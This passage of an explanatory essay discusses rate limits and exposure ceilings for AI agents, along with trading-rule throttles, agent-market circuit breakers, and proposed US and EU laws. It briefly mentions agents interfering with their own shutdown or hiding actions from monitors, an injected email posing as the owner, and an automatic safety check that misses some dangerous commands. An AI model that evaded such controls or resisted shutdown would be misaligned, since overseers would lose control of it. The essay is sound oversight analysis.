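The owner sets the ceiling with the exposure formula. A faulty score can slow the agent too much or fail to slow it, but it can't raise the exposure above what the owner has accepted. The adaptive part only has to reduce ordinary losses, so its errors matter less.

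The ceiling should cover only the harmful actions. If it covers only deletions and emails to strangers, the mailbox agent can still read 60 or more messages a minute. A daily limit of 50 deletions guards against slow attacks, and would stop one like the attack at 18:00 after 25 minutes.

A cap that adjusts to risk should fall quickly and recover slowly. If it returned to normal after one quiet minute, an agent could alternate between bursts and pauses. The cap should also drop to its lowest level whenever the risk score is missing. Yang's software similarly sends an action for review whenever the language model that should judge it is unavailable.

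The ceiling determines the worst case, so neither the agent nor the software that calculates the risk score should be able to raise it. RATION raises its own thresholds by half, which is reasonable for an adaptive limit, but a ceiling that did the same would soon stop limiting the agent. ClawSentry lets only the operator grant a session extra authority, through a channel that content the agent reads can't access, so an email that claims to come from the owner can't grant that authority.

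For a private mailbox, the owner can raise the ceiling. In a company, the team that runs the agent wants to finish the work and may not bear any loss, so the people responsible for the affected system should approve the change. They should see the new exposure in plain terms, such as "up to 1,100 customer records in the time we need to stop it". The change should expire when the job ends. If the same team asks for a higher ceiling every week, the normal one is probably too low for the work, and the operator should either shorten the time it needs to stop the agent or find a safer way to do the job before raising the ceiling permanently.

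## Laws and proposals that would limit how fast AI agents act

Companies that limit how fast their own agents act usually do so voluntarily, but regulators in Europe and the United States require firms that trade by algorithm to limit automated orders. Those rules apply to trading programs whether or not they use AI, so they show how a legal duty to cap an automated system can work.

### Limits that trading firms must already have

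The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017) requires investment firms that use algorithmic trading to have "repeated automated execution throttles", which count how many times a program has applied a trading strategy. After "a pre-determined number of repeated executions", the system must be "automatically disabled until re-enabled by a designated staff member". Britain kept the regulation in its own law when it left the EU.

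The regulation sets no number or time period, so each firm chooses its own. The throttle is therefore closer to a budget than to a rate cap, like the mailbox owner's allowance of 50 deletions, which refills only when the owner has looked at the log. If a firm sets its throttle at 200 executions and no execution can lose more than €5,000, a faulty program can lose at most €1 million before it stops, however long that takes, provided the count doesn't reset in the meantime. But the article doesn't require the staff member to find the fault before switching the system back on, and restarting it with the fault still present puts another €1 million at risk.

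Other articles deal with the time a person needs to step in. The firm's monitoring software must raise an alert within five seconds of a problem. Staff must then respond "in a timely manner", but the articles set no specific deadline for them. The trader in charge and a separate risk team with the authority to challenge the trader must both watch the program in real time. The firm must also be able to stop the program and immediately cancel all the firm's unexecuted orders on every exchange it uses.

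The regulation also limits the value and size of each order and the number of messages a firm sends. The firm must count every order toward these limits as soon as it sends the order, which avoids the recording delays that let spending exceed a hard cap. The firm can send an order that its controls have blocked only for a specific trade in exceptional circumstances. The risk team must verify the exception, and a designated person must authorize it.

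The American market access rule, as the SEC adopted it in 2010 (*17 CFR § 240.15c3–5*, 2011), requires a broker to reject any order that would exceed a pre-set credit or capital threshold. The broker must also reject orders that appear to be duplicates and orders outside "appropriate price or size parameters", judged one at a time or "over a short period of time". The rule doesn't define a short period or set a maximum number of orders.

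The broker has to reject any order over the limit, but the program that sent it can keep running, so the rule has no restart procedure and doesn't specify who may restart trading. A looping program can keep trading as long as its orders stay within the limits, including the credit threshold. The customer can't raise that threshold because the financial limits must stay under the broker's "direct and exclusive control". The broker's chief executive has to certify every year that the controls comply.

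Both rules let firms set limits that suit their business, but a firm can set a limit too high to stop anything, or fail to enforce it. The American rule was already in force in 2012, when Knight Capital had an account limit that couldn't block orders.

### Proposals for markets and websites that agents use

In *Distributional AGI Safety*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) think AI able to do any task people routinely do could first appear in a network of many agents that hire, pay and instruct one another, even if no single agent has all the necessary skills. They propose keeping the agents in a controlled market with circuit breakers, which are automatic rules that slow or halt activity when a measured quantity crosses a threshold.

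The paper suggests triggers such as a rapid rise in transactions between agents, one group taking an unusual share of resources, and a high rate of new tools. At the first tier of response, the market's software would raise transaction costs for the fastest agents or limit their API calls. At the highest tier, it would pause all non-essential activity. A halt would automatically send the problem for analysis, and full activity would resume only after the problem was diagnosed and, if necessary, under control. The market's operator would enforce these rules. Every agent, including those created by other agents, would need an identity tied to a legal owner, which would let the operator add up the actions of all of an owner's agents. The paper gives no thresholds.

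Tomašev and colleagues also discuss a small tax on each interaction between agents. At one cent per interaction, an agent that queries a service 100 times a second would pay $3,600 an hour, while one that makes 20 requests an hour would pay 20 cents. The tax would discourage spam, but an agent that leaks a customer database in one message would pay only a cent. The paper acknowledges that such taxes have downsides. For example, trading became more expensive for everyone under Canada's message fees.

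*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems*, which the Gradient Institute wrote for the Australian government, describes how agents could destabilize an ordinary market. Suppose many people use agents to find the cheapest insurance. One insurer lowers its price slightly, and thousands of agents switch to it at once. The insurer raises its price in response to the demand, and the agents all leave for the next-cheapest company, which raises its price too.

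The report suggests a mandatory delay between an agent's decision and its effect on the market, citing Hadfield and Koh's *An Economy of AI Agents* (2025) for the idea. If one round of switching takes a second, customers could change insurer 600 times in ten minutes, but a ten-minute delay would reduce that to about once. The delay would also let the insurer see thousands of pending switches before they happen and give a person time to suspend them. It wouldn't end the cycle of switching, because the agents would still respond to the same prices and all wait the same time.

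Along with the delay, the report proposes monitoring the whole population of agents, with pauses or rate limits when too many move together. Some thresholds would be hidden from participants so that their agents can't learn to stay just below them. Hidden thresholds suit a private marketplace better than a law, since people need to know what a law forbids.

A delay can also protect a single buyer. In one of the report's examples, a company mistakenly authorizes its agent to spend $20,000 instead of $10,000, then corrects the limit during the negotiation. The agent checked its limit only at the start, so it agrees to a price above $10,000. If the marketplace holds each deal for a clearance period, the company can still cancel.

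A marketplace can impose these controls on everyone who joins it, but nobody has that authority over the open internet, where the report recommends that each organization set hard limits on its own agents' actions, tool calls and use of resources. The report makes no policy recommendations, so none of these controls is a proposed law.

Since July 2025, Cloudflare has blocked AI crawlers, programs that collect web pages in bulk, unless a site's owner permits them. Bandara and colleagues propose that websites limit agents' rates instead of blocking them. An agent acting for an anonymous person would get limited free access, and one acting for a subscriber would get the subscriber's access. A company collecting text to train a model would have to negotiate a license. Sites would block only malicious behavior.

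Each site would publish its limits in a file called agents.txt. The paper's sample file allows a personal agent 100,000 tokens a day, or 50 pages at 2,000 tokens each, and sets no limit for a subscriber's agent. Agent operators would sign their identity cryptographically, which would make them harder to impersonate. But a signature doesn't prove what an agent is for, so a registered operator could collect training text while declaring personal use.

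These limits ration content and server capacity, but they do little for oversight because they count the text an agent reads. If a site returns a 200-token confirmation for each submitted form, the free allowance covers 500 forms a day. A site operator worried about false bookings or fake reviews would need a separate cap on submissions.

### What a current bill and the EU AI Act require

Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* in the U.S. House of Representatives in July 2026. The bill would apply to companies that earn at least $500 million a year from selling access to an AI system that took more than $100 million of computing power to develop. It will lapse in early January 2027 unless Congress passes it first.

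The Department of Homeland Security would have to make these companies maintain the ability to stop running a system, end users' access, suspend particular accounts or patterns of use, and shut the system down. Throttling is among the graduated measures that the department would only have to consider requiring, such as slowing a model's output or reducing its computing power. The announcement from Rep. Ted Lieu's office, *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), makes the duty to slow a system sound firmer than it is in the bill's text by describing a requirement to be able to "throttle, suspend, or shut them down".

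The department could also issue emergency orders, but only after determining that a serious incident has occurred. Serious incidents include unintended behavior that causes at least ten deaths or $100 million in damage, and cases where a system interferes with its own shutdown or hides its actions from a monitor. They also include "loss of control", which covers a system pursuing a goal that neither its developer nor its operator intended. Under a broad reading, this could include many ordinary mistakes by agents.

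An order has to be proportionate, and the wording could be read to allow one that slows a system down. A company that disobeyed could owe up to $20 million a day, and an appeal to the department would not suspend the order.

Even if the department required throttling, the measure would be blunt. Halving a model's output rate would roughly halve the speed of a mailbox agent that deletes one message per model response, but it would hardly delay an agent that deletes 1,000 messages with one script. It would also slow harmless agents that use the same model, unless the company could throttle only the accounts causing trouble.

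The EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to have a stop button, which lets a person halt a system but doesn't limit its speed before then. The requirement doesn't cover many agents. As Gardhouse and colleagues explain, a system is high-risk if it serves as a safety component in certain regulated products, is itself such a product, or is meant for one of eight areas, such as education or the administration of justice. An agent that sorts a private mailbox probably isn't high-risk. The EU has postponed the high-risk duties until December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the type of system.

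The table compares the two trading rules, the three sets of proposals and the American bill. The only numerical rate in any of them is the sample limit on how much an agent can read.

| Text | What it does | Trigger | Who enforces it | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU trading regulation | Disables the trading system | A set number of repeated executions | The firm | None |
| US market access rule | Rejects orders | An order over a pre-set limit, or an apparent duplicate | The broker | None |
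| Tomašev and colleagues | Raises costs, limits rates, then pauses the market | A surge in transactions, resource use or new tools | The market's operator | None |
| *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* | Delays transactions; limits rates or pauses activity | Every transaction for delays; agents moving together for the rest | The marketplace | None |
| Bandara and colleagues | Limits how much an agent reads | Declared purpose and login | Each website | 100,000 tokens a day, as a sample |
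| AI Kill Switch Act | Suspends or shuts down a system, and might slow it | A serious incident, for emergency orders | The Department of Homeland Security | None |

An operator who complies with all of these rules could still run an agent that deletes a mailbox in seconds. As with any voluntary limit, the operator would have to calculate the cap from how long a person needs to intervene.

### Slowing agents and slowing AI research

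Some proposals from 2026 aim to slow AI development. The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, has proposed limits on computing power and capability that would restrict the AI labor used in research. These would not limit how fast an agent already in use can act.

A cap on each agent's actions would also be a poor way to restrict research. A laboratory with 1,000 research agents that each take 60 actions a minute could respond to a cap of ten by running 6,000 agents, which would keep the total at 60,000 actions a minute. Restricting the total requires a limit on something all the agents share, such as computing power. Even then, more efficient models could do more research with the same computing power, which is a reason to limit capability too.

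Some of the controls that Tomašev and colleagues propose would slow both agents' actions and the growth of their abilities, but only inside the market where the agents operate. If agents start creating new agents unusually fast, or their success rate on test tasks suddenly jumps, the market's software could isolate them and restrict their resources. In an emergency, it could disable the tools that agents use to modify themselves.

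### Objections and replies

A law that allowed agents 100 actions a minute would have to define an action, because a single call can change one file or 500. The trading rules largely avoid this problem because orders have a standard form and firms set their own limits. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* similarly suggests that marketplace members agree on the meaning of terms such as "place order" and "authorise payment", and that the marketplace's software enforce a common message format. A cap on orders would then count much the same thing for everyone. The report notes that two agents can still interpret the same field differently, and that choosing thresholds for agents is hard. A shared format for orders also would not standardize the commands an agent runs on its owner's computer.

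Tomašev and colleagues' triggers respond to sudden changes, so they partly avoid the need for a fixed number. But somebody still has to decide how large a change should set them off, and a harmful agent that works steadily might never do so.

Enforcement is harder across borders, and it is also harder for open models, which anyone can download and run, because a developer can't shut down copies on other people's computers. The American bill addresses open models only indirectly, by telling the department to consider how companies release their models when it decides which ones to cover. Halting a chain reaction could require several platforms to act together, and *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* notes that no standards body has brought them together to arrange this. It is also unclear what legal protection a company would have if it halted other people's business.

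Another difficulty is that one person can run many agents, each with a separate identity. The same report cites an investigation of Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, that found more than 1.5 million agents but only about 17,000 people behind them. With an average of about 88 agents per person, a cap of ten actions a minute per agent would allow the average owner about 880 actions a minute.

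Proponents reply that the limit should be placed at a point that agents need to pass through. An agent that runs on an open model in another country still needs a marketplace to trade in, and the marketplace can refuse any agent without a verified owner. This is a good answer for purchases, payments and access to websites, but it doesn't help against an agent that breaks into a computer.

Capped agents can also lose business to uncapped ones. If one agent is limited to checking for scarce concert tickets every 30 seconds and another checks ten times a second, the second will get nearly all of them. Tomašev and colleagues expect the same problem with safety checks, which add cost and delay. They suggest certifying safer agents so that customers will pay more for them, but concede that the costs and risks of complex tasks are hard to estimate in advance. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent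 Systems* argues that voluntary restraint fails when agents compete for a shared resource, and that the marketplace should enforce limits on everyone. A common limit would put the two ticket buyers on equal terms, although sellers could still move to a marketplace without one.

Slowing useful agents can do harm too, especially when they are defending against a fast attack. A market-wide pause that spares essential activity works only if someone has already decided what is essential. There is an obvious case for exempting an agent that protects a hospital's network, but there may also be one for exempting the agents that order the hospital's supplies. The tiered design reduces this problem by first slowing only particular agents or parts of the market. The American bill would require the department to consider whether throttling or a shutdown could disrupt critical infrastructure. The EU's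 trading regulation requires firms to be able to shut down a program without causing disorder in the market.

Another reply is to speed up supervision. *Virtual Agent Economies* (2025), an earlier paper by Tomašev and others, argues that oversight should combine several levels and operate "at machine speed", with AI agents making preliminary judgments about other agents. This would let useful agents work quickly and might catch a fault before a person had read the alert. But the approach depends on how often the AI overseers are right, and Claude Code's automatic check missed about one in nine of the dangerous commands planted in Anthropic's test.
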